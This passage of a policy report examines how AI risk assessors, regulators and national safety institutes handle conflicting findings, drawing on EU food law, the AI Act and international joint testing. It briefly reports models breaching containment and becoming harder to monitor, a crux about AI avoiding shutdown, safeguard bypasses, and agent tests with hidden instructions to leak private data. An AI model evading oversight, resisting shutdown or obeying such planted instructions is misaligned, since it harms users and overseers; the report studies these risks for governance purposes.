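Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give the October terms in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and describe their review as relatively lightweight. The November redactions appear in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions freely and list the important evidence it could not discuss. It said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

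Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied the same day. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he writes that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. The second reason is fair, but Anthropic chose the redactions and was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Anthropic promised its own analysis, including where it stands against its safety policy, so the threshold question was still open.

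Assessors can still look for the cause of a disagreement when evidence is redacted. A second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality terms as METR, could read the same evidence and say whether it agrees with METR. The public could then compare the two judgements without seeing the data.

### Risk cases

A reviewer who works through a developer's claims may miss a danger that the developer left out. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) propose that outside experts write a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, for regulators to read alongside the developer's safety case. They compare this to putting the AI system on trial. The idea comes from Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, and then suggested replacing safety cases with risk cases so that assessors would focus on what could fail.

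Clymer and colleagues want several rounds of written argument and in-person discussion, similar to the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees. These committees consist of outside experts and vote formally. They often let the public take part, and they put discussions on record unless they involve sensitive commercial information.

For Heron 2, the risk case could describe one route in detail. A criminal gang poses as a security firm to pass the developer's vetting. It divides the attack into requests that look harmless, then uses the results on a water company whose alarms are out of date. The risk case would include evidence for each step, such as a test in which a fake firm got through the vetting. If the developer shows that one step is impossible, this route fails, but other routes may remain. The developer has the harder task, because its safety case has to cover all the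 routes, while one sound route is enough for a risk case.

This is a good way to find gaps, but a team whose job is to argue for danger may exaggerate it. The developer will usually have better information and more money than that team. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators fund competent testing organisations so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case. Someone also has to have the authority to decide between the two cases, and for most AI releases only the developer has it. A trial gives each side a reason to hide its weak points, so it is better for reaching a decision than for discovering why people disagree.

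### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a study together. Before they see any data, they agree on the method and write down what each possible result would mean, often with the help of a neutral mediator. Neither side can then easily blame an unwelcome result on a bad test.

The method comes from psychology, where it has resolved at least one well-known conflict. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton had found that people's daily happiness stops rising above a certain income, while Matthew Killingsworth found that it keeps rising. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers reanalysed the data together in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023) and found that the plateau existed only among the least happy people. Most people scored near the top of the older questionnaire, so it could distinguish degrees of unhappiness but not degrees of happiness, just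 as a saturated AI benchmark cannot distinguish between models that score near its maximum.

AISI and Anthropic could have used such a design for their replays of the Mythos 5 incident. A shared plan would probably have exposed their different starting points before either team ran anything.

The Forecasting Research Institute applied the method to AI risk in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 22 people who disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, made up of experts in the field, had a median estimate of 20%. The sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records on other topics, had a median of 0.12%. The participants discussed the arguments and searched for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates most.

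Neither group moved much towards the other. Resolving one of the best cruxes would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. One leading crux was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The study found little sign that the groups had misunderstood each other or that different expectations about the next few years explained the gap. They did differ in their longer-term expectations and their general views of how the world works. The groups were much closer on the probability of a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the concerned group at 40%.

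This was a small study of an extreme question, and nobody can observe the answer for decades. Assessors of a single model are more likely to narrow their disagreement because they can often test its cruxes within weeks. Heron 2's developer believes that an alarm after the first failed attempt would stop most attacks on a water company, and the evaluator doubts it. They could build a cyber range with human defenders and agree on 60 runs. The developer predicts that Heron 2 will succeed in fewer than 5% of them, and the evaluator predicts more than 30%. If Heron 2 succeeds twice, the true rate is probably between 1% and 11%, so the evaluator's prediction was wrong, at least for defenders of that quality.

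### The IDEA protocol

Some disagreements will remain after every feasible test. For these, assessors can use structured expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting, discussing and combining experts' probability estimates. *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) explains one version, IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), for ecologists and conservation scientists.

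A facilitator gives a varied group of experts a precisely worded question and the relevant evidence. Each expert answers privately, giving the lowest plausible probability, then the highest, then a best estimate. Asking for the extremes first discourages people from fixing on one number and drawing a narrow range around it. The facilitator then shows everyone the answers without names, and the experts discuss why the answers differ, looking for evidence that only some of them have and for different readings of the question. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these mathematically, usually as a simple average.

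The experts don't have to agree, unlike the members of a crisis committee that has to produce a joint statement. The private second round protects people who still disagree with a senior colleague. But the procedure can't correct a mistake that all the experts share or supply evidence that nobody has.

### Combining 1%, 10% and 30%

Suppose Heron 2's three assessors estimate the probability that somebody uses the model to cut off a city's water within a year of unrestricted sale. The developer says 1%, the evaluator 10% and the institute 30%.

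The simple average is (1 + 10 + 30) ÷ 3, or 13.7%. The geometric mean of odds is a common alternative. It turns each probability *p* into odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), which gives 1/99, 1/9 and 3/7. The cube root of their product is about 0.078, which converts back to a probability of 7.3%.

The simple average depends mostly on the highest estimate, while the geometric mean gives more influence to estimates near zero. If the developer estimated 0.01% instead of 1%, the simple average would barely change, at 13.3%, but the geometric mean would fall to 1.7%. An assessor with an interest in the outcome could exploit this, so the assessors should choose the formula before anyone submits an estimate.

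Either formula can mislead when estimates share evidence. Suppose two more organisations read the institute's report, do no testing of their own and also estimate 30%. The simple average rises to 20.2% and the geometric mean to 13.4%, although there is no new evidence.

Averages can also be too low. Suppose two assessors both start with a 1% estimate that a danger is real, and each then finds independent evidence that is eleven times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Each assessor's estimate rises to 10%, so the average is also 10%. Someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the original odds of 1/99 by 11 twice and get 55%. If both assessors had found the same piece of evidence, 10% would be correct. Nobody can tell which answer is right from the two estimates alone, so assessors should publish the evidence behind each number.

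Estimates that answer different questions cause a worse problem. In the discussion, the institute explains that it gave 30% on the assumption that a foreign service had already stolen Heron 2's weights. It thinks the chance of such a theft this year is 10%, and it agrees with the developer that the risk without a theft is 1%. Its answer to the original question is therefore 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 1%, or 3.9%. Correcting this misunderstanding lowers the simple average from 13.7% to 5.0% and the geometric mean from 7.3% to 3.4%.

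### Does the disagreement change the decision?

Assessors don't have to resolve a disagreement that doesn't affect what anyone should do. Suppose that delaying the unrestricted sale of Heron 2 causes a loss of 1 unit but prevents a loss of 20 units if the attack would otherwise happen. Delay is worthwhile when the probability of the attack times 20 is greater than 1, which means a probability above 5%.

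The original estimates of 1%, 10% and 30% lie on both sides of the 5% threshold for delay, so the disagreement affects the decision. Both averages are above 5% and would favour delay. But after the institute's correction, only the evaluator's 10% is above the threshold, and the remaining dispute is about whether alarms stop attacks, so the joint test with human defenders is worth running. If its result persuades the evaluator to lower its estimate to 3%, the three estimates will range from 1% to 3.9%. The assessors will still disagree by a factor of almost four, but none will have a reason to delay. If their estimates had been 6%, 10% and 30%, all three would have supported a delay and could have argued about the exact figure during it.

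The 5% line depends on how bad an attack and a delay would each be, and on how much the delay would reduce the chance of an attack. If the delay would only halve that chance, the line rises to 10%. If the institute thinks that losing a city's water is ten times as bad as the developer does, its line falls to 0.5%, and it should favour delay even at the developer's estimate of 1%. The two would then appear to disagree about the model when they actually disagree about the value of what could be lost. More testing would not help with that, so assessors should state how bad they think each outcome would be separately from how likely they think it is.

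Even a very large disagreement can be irrelevant to a decision. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the concerned group's risk estimate was more than 160 times the sceptics'. Both groups should still support a precaution that costs 1 unit and reliably prevents a loss of 2,000, because it is worthwhile whenever the probability of the loss is above 0.05%. They would disagree about a precaution against the same loss that costs 100 units, because it is worthwhile only above 5%.

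## Is anyone obliged to resolve conflicting official findings?

METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports with Anthropic's permission, and the two compared their conclusions voluntarily. European Union law requires some official bodies to address their disagreements. If the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on risks in food, disagrees with another scientific body, the two must try to resolve the disagreement and explain it publicly if they can't. AI law imposes no such duty for assessments of models.

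### Article 30 of the EU's food law

The duty is in Article 30 of Regulation 178/2002. The current text on EUR-Lex sets out these steps:

1. EFSA looks out for opinions from bodies with similar tasks that might conflict with its own, so that it can spot a conflict early.
2. It contacts the other body. The two share all the relevant information and identify the points they may dispute.
3. They cooperate to resolve the divergence, bearing in mind the aim of a high level of protection for health and the environment.
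4. If they fail, they write a joint report on the disputed issues, the uncertainties in the data and the underlying reasons for the divergence, including differences in method.
5. They publish the report. If the other body is an EU agency or a scientific committee, EFSA also presents it to the European Commission.

A 2025 amendment introduced the duty to give reasons. Before that, a joint document only had to cover the disputed issues and the uncertainties, so two agencies could comply without explaining why they disagreed.

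The article sets no deadline for the joint report. Jutta Paulus, a member of the European Parliament, proposed a six-month limit, according to Parltrack's *1 Amendments of Jutta PAULUS related to 2023/0455(COD)*, but the adopted text doesn't include it. An EU regulation also can't compel an agency in London or Washington to cooperate.

Article 30 also doesn't determine which opinion is right. The Commission or another authority still has to make the decision, possibly with two incompatible opinions in front of it. Under Article 32d of the same law, the Commission can ask EFSA to commission new studies to verify disputed evidence in exceptional cases of "serious controversies or conflicting results".

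The procedure has resolved some disputes. EFSA's *Cases of potential scientific divergence* (2018) begins with four cases from between 2006 and 2014 and marks three as solved. The exception is a 2011 dispute with the French agency ANSES over bisphenol A, a chemical used to make hard plastics and resins. In 2023 EFSA disagreed with two other agencies about the same chemical, this time from the opposite side.

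### Bisphenol A

In 2011 EFSA was less worried than ANSES. FoodBev reported that EFSA defended its existing limit and pointed out that ANSES had only identified hazards, while EFSA had assessed the full risk. In April 2023 EFSA cut its own limit by a factor of 20,000.

The limit for bisphenol A is a tolerable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk. EFSA lowered it from 4,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) arrived at 200 nanograms, which is 20 times lower than EFSA's old value and 1,000 times higher than its new one (BeverageDaily, *‘Bisphenol A in food is a health risk’*, 2023). A person weighing 70 kg could take in up to 14 nanograms a day according to EFSA and up to 14,000 according to BfR.

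The agencies based their values on different effects. EFSA used an increase in Th17 cells, a type of immune cell, in mice. BfR used reduced sperm counts in rats, according to its *Bisphenol A in everyday products*. It considers the Th17 increase unsuitable for predicting harm in people, and notes that population studies have not shown a causal link between bisphenol A and immune effects, though some of those studies have weaknesses. BfR also criticised how EFSA selected and weighted the literature.

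The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had similar objections. The UK's Committee on Toxicity, which advises the country's food regulator, lists the points on which the two agencies differed. They disagreed about whether to base a limit on an intermediate effect (a change in the body that might lead to illness) or only on the illness itself, how to select studies, and how far results in animals apply to people.

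This gap mattered for the decision, unlike many gaps between estimates. EFSA's exposure estimates, based on data from 2008 to 2012, put average and high consumers of all ages two to three orders of magnitude above its new limit, according to the Committee on Toxicity. The same estimates are around or below BfR's limit, according to bibra, a toxicology consultancy. So depending on which agency was right, either almost everyone was consuming too much or most people were not.

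All three agencies knew about the conflict long before EFSA finished. EFSA opened its draft, with an even lower limit of 0.04 nanograms, to public comment in December 2021. EMA objected during that consultation, according to its later joint report with EFSA, and BfR's *Draft Opinion on Bisphenol A* (2022) followed in July. EFSA then raised its value fivefold, but the agencies still disagreed widely. EFSA published its final opinion on 19 April 2023, and the Food Packaging Forum gives the same date for its joint reports with EMA and BfR, so readers of the new limit could also read why the other two agencies rejected it.

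The argument continued after the joint reports. Plastics Europe, a trade association, complained that EFSA had given too little weight to the other agencies' views. A year later, dozens of scientists and clinicians defended EFSA in a journal article and criticised BfR and the US Food and Drug Administration, according to AgencyIQ's *EFSA’s novel BPA assessment approach defended amid national regulatory dissent*. Some of EFSA's defenders had long criticised how regulators assess such chemicals, so their support was not surprising.

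In December 2024 the Commission banned bisphenol A in most materials that touch food, with a transition period of 18 months for most products and up to three years for some. In practice it followed EFSA. The food law requires the Commission to take particular account of EFSA's opinions, which gave EFSA an advantage over BfR. Article 30 did not require the Commission to explain why it preferred one limit to the other.

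The joint reports were still useful because they traced a thousandfold gap to a few questions of method. The most important is probably whether a change in immune cells should count as harm before anyone has linked it to disease. Measuring exposure more precisely would not answer that. AI assessors similarly have to decide whether success on a cyber range should count as danger before anyone has seen an attack on a defended network.

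### Hazard and risk in the glyphosate dispute

Agencies often explain a conflict by distinguishing hazard from risk, as EFSA did in 2011. A hazard finding concerns whether something can cause harm, while a risk finding also considers how much of it people encounter. In the best-known example, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in 2015. That is a hazard finding, so a regulator could accept it and still conclude that the traces in bread pose a negligible risk.

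The distinction explains only part of the dispute. EFSA concluded later that year that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic *hazard*, so the two bodies disagreed about the same kind of question. They used partly different evidence, since IARC considered only publicly available studies while EFSA also had unpublished ones from industry. IARC also looked at commercial weedkillers, which contain other ingredients, while EFSA assessed the pure substance.

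IARC was not an EU or national body, so Article 30 as it then stood did not require a joint report. The Commission renewed glyphosate's approval for ten years in 2023.

Developers can make the same distinction between hazard and risk when an institute tests a model with its safeguards off. The test result is closer to a hazard finding, and the developer's claim about its product is closer to a risk finding. But if the developer also claims that the model itself stays within its limits, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, the distinction doesn't resolve the conflict.

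### The EU AI Act: from an alert to a recall

The EU's AI Act puts the Commission, acting through its AI Office, in charge of general-purpose AI models. Article 68 gives the AI Office a scientific panel of independent experts, and Articles 90 to 93 set out how a suspicion about a model can lead to action.

The panel can start the process with a "qualified alert" under Article 90. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), it can do so if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", a category with stricter duties. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), at least half the members plus one must support an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, although it can pause this period by asking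 for more information. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert.

Article 91 allows the Commission to demand documents and information from the developer. The panel can ask the Commission to do so if a third of its members agree. Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. The Commission can appoint outside experts, including panel members, to carry out the evaluation, and can request access to the model and its source code.

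Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can first hold a structured dialogue with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers there legally binding.

Article 94 gives the developer a right to reply by applying the procedural rights in the EU's product-safety rules. The Commission must state its grounds and normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before it imposes a measure. In an emergency, it can act first and hear the developer afterwards. Before it fines a developer, it must also send its preliminary findings and hear the developer's response.

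Outside assessors have no matching right to be heard. Suppose an evaluator reports that Heron 2 can take over a defended network, and the developer persuades the Commission that the test was flawed. These articles don't require the Commission to show the evaluator the developer's argument or to publish its reasons for accepting it. The Act protects the developer because it is the one facing a penalty. That is reasonable, but it leaves the evaluator unable to insist on a hearing even when the dispute is scientific.

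### What happens to dissent on the scientific panel?

EFSA's panels also decide by majority, but the food law adds that "minority opinions shall be recorded". The regulation on the AI panel has no such requirement. It does require the panel to adopt rules of procedure, including on voting, so the panel could add the requirement itself.

With 60 members, an alert needs 31 votes. If 40 members vote on an alert about Heron 2 and 30 support it, the alert fails. The regulation doesn't require anyone to publish the vote or the reasons on either side. Thirty experts could therefore suspect that a model is dangerous without the public or the developer learning of it. The same 30 experts could still authorise a request for information, which needs only 20 votes.

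The members may also have seen different evidence. If the Commission obtains confidential documents at the panel's request, only the member leading the task and up to two contributors can read them. The other 57 would have to vote on an alert relying mostly on a summary from those three. This protects trade secrets, but it makes recording disagreement more important, because a dissent by one of the three readers would be much more informative than one by a member who had not seen the documents.

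If the AI Office refuses the panel's request for information, it must give reasons, and it has to report regularly on such requests to the AI Board, where the member states sit. The rules for alerts are weaker, although an alert is the more serious step. The AI Office must inform the Board before it acts on an alert, but the regulation doesn't require it to give reasons for closing one. This seems to be the easiest gap to fix. The AI Office could publish a short statement whenever it closes an alert, leaving out any confidential details.

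Panel members are not allowed to work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, but few people have tested frontier models without some connection to the companies. The European Commission's list of members includes Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which has an agreement to study OpenAI's models. The Commission has also hired METR to help its regulators spot signs that models are evading human oversight (The Irish Times, 2026). If either organisation's findings conflicted with OpenAI's, the Commission should choose someone else to assess the dispute. Its rules let it consider conflicts of interest when it assigns panel members.

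### How has the EU used these powers since August 2026?

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

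The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents. It then contributed questions to further requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to report every instance in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in response. Uuk (2026) adds in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

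The Commission's announcement, published on 25 November after the panel's second regular meeting, mentions no qualified alert, Commission evaluation or order to restrict a model. An open letter that Uuk summarises urges the EU to follow up the requests with those steps, up to fines and removal from the market. So far, the Commission appears to have used only the first of its powers.

A request for information produces the developer's own account, which limits what the Commission can learn about a conflict. One complaint in the letter is that the Act's most demanding duties already depend on what companies declare about themselves. For two of the incidents, the Commission can compare the developer's answers with what AISI and METR have published. If they differ, the Commission could run its own tests under Article 92. Unlike EFSA, it would not have to publish an explanation of the difference.

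The AI Act contains a duty to settle one type of official conflict, but it applies to AI products rather than to the underlying models. Under Article 81, if one country's market regulator restricts a product and another country's regulator objects within three months, the Commission must consult the first regulator and the company. It must then decide, normally within six months, whether the restriction was justified. This goes further than Article 30 because it requires a decision by a deadline, but the two regulators don't have to explain publicly why they disagreed.

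### Auditors in California and the White House accord

American proposals have relied more on private auditors. SB 813, a California bill from 2025, would let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. The original version would have given developers of certified models a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The certifying organisation could withdraw the certificate if the model stopped meeting its standards.

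A certifier's adverse finding would therefore deprive the developer of some legal protection, but it would not stop a release. Two certifiers that disagreed would not have to explain why. Since one certificate would be enough for the defence, a developer that expected a strict certifier to refuse could go to a lenient one. The main safeguard against this would be the attorney general's power to revoke a certifier's approval. A court might hear about the refusal in a lawsuit, but only after someone had been harmed.

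AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would require auditors to register with a state agency and would let people report misconduct by a registered auditor. This could make audits more trustworthy, since auditors with a record of careless work would be easier to identify. But a complaint about an auditor's conduct doesn't settle whether a finding was correct, and an honest, competent auditor can still disagree with an honest developer.

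The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker still. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* describes commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. An auditor's adverse finding would presumably go to that committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so no one outside the company could compel the committee to respond to the finding.

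| Instrument | Who receives an adverse finding? | Who must answer it? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 30, food law | The other scientific body | Both bodies, in a public joint report if they can't agree | The Commission or another authority |
| AI Act, panel alert | The AI Office | The AI Office, by acting or closing the alert | The Commission, after hearing the developer |
| AI Act, Article 81 | The Commission, after a regulator objects | The regulator that imposed the restriction, in consultation | The Commission, by a deadline |
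| SB 813, original form | The developer | Nobody | The certifier on the certificate, the developer on release |
| White House accord | Presumably a committee of the company's board | Nobody by law | The company |

Only Article 30 requires bodies that disagree to jointly explain why. The AI Act leaves a conflict over a model to the Commission, while the California bill and the accord let the developer decide whether to release it.

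### Could Article 30 work for AI?

An equivalent duty for AI would most naturally apply to public bodies, such as the AI Office and the national institutes in EU countries. In food safety, the company supplies evidence and answers questions but does not help write the joint report. An AI developer should probably have the same role, because if it had to agree to every sentence, it could delay the report until its model was on sale.

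The AI version would also need a deadline. The agencies published their joint reports 16 months after EFSA's draft on bisphenol A, and the chemical didn't change in that time. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI released the model's successor in September. A joint report on Sol that took 16 months would have appeared in late 2027. A first report would have to come within weeks, even if it only listed the differences in model version, safeguards and elicitation and identified the test that might explain any remaining disagreement.

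The second step of Article 30 would be the hardest to copy. EFSA and BfR could read the same mouse studies and still disagree about them, but two AI institutes may not be able to share all their attack scenarios, and one may have tested a version of the model that the other has never been allowed to see.

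## Can national institutes reach common findings when one government controls access?

In September 2026 Anthropic released its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to a group of American organisations. Britain's AISI, which had tested earlier Anthropic models before their release, could not examine it. If an American institute had called the model safe, AISI would have had no way to confirm or dispute that finding.

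National institutes have spent two years trying to make their test methods comparable, with some success. But comparable methods are useful only if the institutes can test the same models, and access to the most capable models depends largely on the United States.

### The network's joint tests

The institutes work together through a network whose members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, with the United Kingdom as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

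The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint test, which covered a single model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes it as a "proof-of-concept". In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both long out of date. The business magazine Raconteur reports that AISI found o1 roughly comparable to the older GPT-4o. According to the magazine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet far outperformed other models in biological research, but AISI could bypass its safeguards in several ways.

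The second round tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has separate chapters on nine languages, including Cantonese, Kiswahili and Telugu. The United States is not listed as a participant in this round or the next.

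The third round tested agents, and the network published its results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a full account. Half of the round concerned fraud and leaks of private information. Two models, called A and B, each attempted 156 tasks in English and eight other languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as retrieving someone else's chat history. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger.

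Singapore ran the main tests, and the other institutes translated the tasks and graded the results in their own languages. These results therefore show more about how institutes grade an agent than about whether they would get the same behaviour from it. Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average and Model B 23%. Two other models also graded the agents, and they disagreed with the human graders in 15–36% and 23–41% of cases, depending on the language. The model graders were usually more lenient. For example, they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

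The human graders sometimes disagreed with each other too, for instance over whether an agent does harm by sending a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before the test.

Some apparent differences in safety were differences in ability. Model B's leak rate was 8 percentage points lower in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that graded the Farsi results believes this was because the model was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, and expects it to become less safe as its Farsi improves. Other differences may be noise. Model A passed 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi, but each figure comes from a single run. If the two sets of tasks were independent samples, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time.

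### What changed when three institutes varied the test

The other half of the third round is a better example for future work. AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran hacking tests on two open models, E and F, using the benchmarks Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks). They first ran the same baseline, with ten attempts per task and a budget of 2.5 million tokens, to check that their set-ups were consistent. Each institute then changed different settings, one at a time.

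| What changed | Effect |
|---|---|
| The benchmark | The largest effect: both models did far worse on Cybench |
| Temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is | Model E did worse at high temperatures, while Model F hardly changed |
| Token budget, from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| Wording of the agent's instructions | No significant effect |
| Removing one of the agent's tools | No significant effect |
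| Attempts per task, from five to ten | Little reduction in uncertainty |

Two institutes that each tested only one of the models could easily have reached opposite conclusions about temperature. Model F's other settings already excluded unlikely words, which probably protected it at high temperatures, while Model E had no such limit. The institute testing Model E would have reported that temperature matters a great deal, the one testing Model F would have reported that it doesn't, and neither would have had a reason to suspect the other settings.

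The teams also found broken tasks. The instructions for one Intercode task were to read "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four failures in ten attempts. Another task needed a file from the internet that the test environment couldn't reach, and both models failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The faults may have made both models look weaker than they were, but they don't explain every failure, because a better model might have found a way round them.

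The finding on token budgets soon became outdated. Seah and colleagues warned that it might not hold for more capable models, and AISI later found that budgets of up to 100 million tokens brought large gains on long attacks. Institutes therefore need to set an expiry date for the test settings they agree on.

The exercise was meant to improve methods, and its account identifies the models only by letter. That probably made cooperation easier, because no institute had to endorse or dispute a verdict on a company's product. As a result, the institutes also got no practice in resolving such disputes.

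### The network's first guidance

The network met again in Seoul in the summer of 2026 and completed its first guidance document. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is written for outside evaluators who use existing tests that a program can grade. It recommends always scoring models the same way, because otherwise a comparison partly measures differences between graders. Elicitation can differ between models if the aim is to measure each model's best performance, since a prompt that works well for one may work badly for another.

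ARC Prize makes the same distinction with its two harnesses, and it seems right. The document also tells evaluators to check automated grading against human judgement on a representative sample. The institutes did this in the third round and found that the grading models were too lenient.

However, the guidance does not cover agents, safeguards, a model's tendency to behave in certain ways, studies of how much a model helps people, or the interpretation of results. It mostly covers what this report earlier called routine questions. The disputes over GPT-6 Astra, Mythos 5 and the attack on Hugging Face all concerned agents, so an evaluator who followed the guidance perfectly could still have taken either side. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that members will next agree on further practices, with particular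 attention to agents.

Individual members have published on some harder questions. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as transparent as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method but withhold dangerous material, such as datasets on chemical weapons or details of jailbreaks. France's institute recommends that evaluators with few resources first ask which results would change the next decision, then begin with light tests. Both suggestions would help institutes compare their work, but neither requires them to.

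### Should every institute use the same tests?

Developers have an obvious reason to want common tests, since preparing access, staff and documentation for two different sets adds to their costs. Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models to AISI but repeated their objections to the lack of standardisation between the British and American institutes. The magazine doesn't quote either company, so it is unclear exactly what they wanted. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* argues that standardised evaluations would also make it cheaper to operate across borders, even between countries that regulate AI differently, and could make it easier for new companies to enter the market.

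Common tests also protect the public from selective quotation. If Britain and the United States test Heron differently and get different scores, its developer can advertise the better one. If both countries used the same test, the developer would have to explain any difference in the scores.

The argument against a single test is that every institute would share its mistakes. Suppose three institutes each have their own test, which misses a dangerous ability 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time. If they all use one test and the fault lies in the test, all three will miss it 20% of the time, and their matching reports will look like strong evidence of safety.

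If a common flaw causes half of each institute's misses, all three will miss the ability about 10% of the time, which removes about half of the benefit of having three institutes test for it.

Institutes already share software and guidance. Several other national institutes and evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The third joint test used CAISI's version of Cybench, although the United States did not take part. The network's guidance builds on a document from CAISI's parent body, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Shared software isn't necessarily worse, because more people use it and report its faults, but somebody has to look for them. A search of the transcripts for technical problems found the wrong file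 name in Intercode, and institutes that simply run a popular benchmark and publish the score will repeat such mistakes.

The best arrangement would probably build on the three institutes' hacking tests. As in those tests, every team would first run a small common test under identical conditions to see whether their results match. Each team would then use its own tasks, elicitation and threat models, rather than just varying a few settings. If the common scores match and the others don't, the difference lies in the methods. Local questions, such as how a model behaves in Telugu, also need local tests. The common test should change regularly, because it becomes too easy as models improve and developers could train for it.

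### The access dispute of 2026

None of this helps an institute that can't get access to the model. AISI has no legal power to demand access, so it relies on agreements with developers. In 2026 the American government showed that it could interrupt those agreements.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. That month, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee, saying Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. De Zoete added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

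On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. Politico cited a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter (CNA, *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and the official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

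There is therefore strong evidence that the request was made, but its effect is less certain. Mint writes that Anthropic "appears to have followed the request so far", but the only reason Anthropic gave was that the model was available to a set of American organisations. The company may have withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request or for its own reasons. British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

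On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the policy, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, so his announcement doesn't show whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1.

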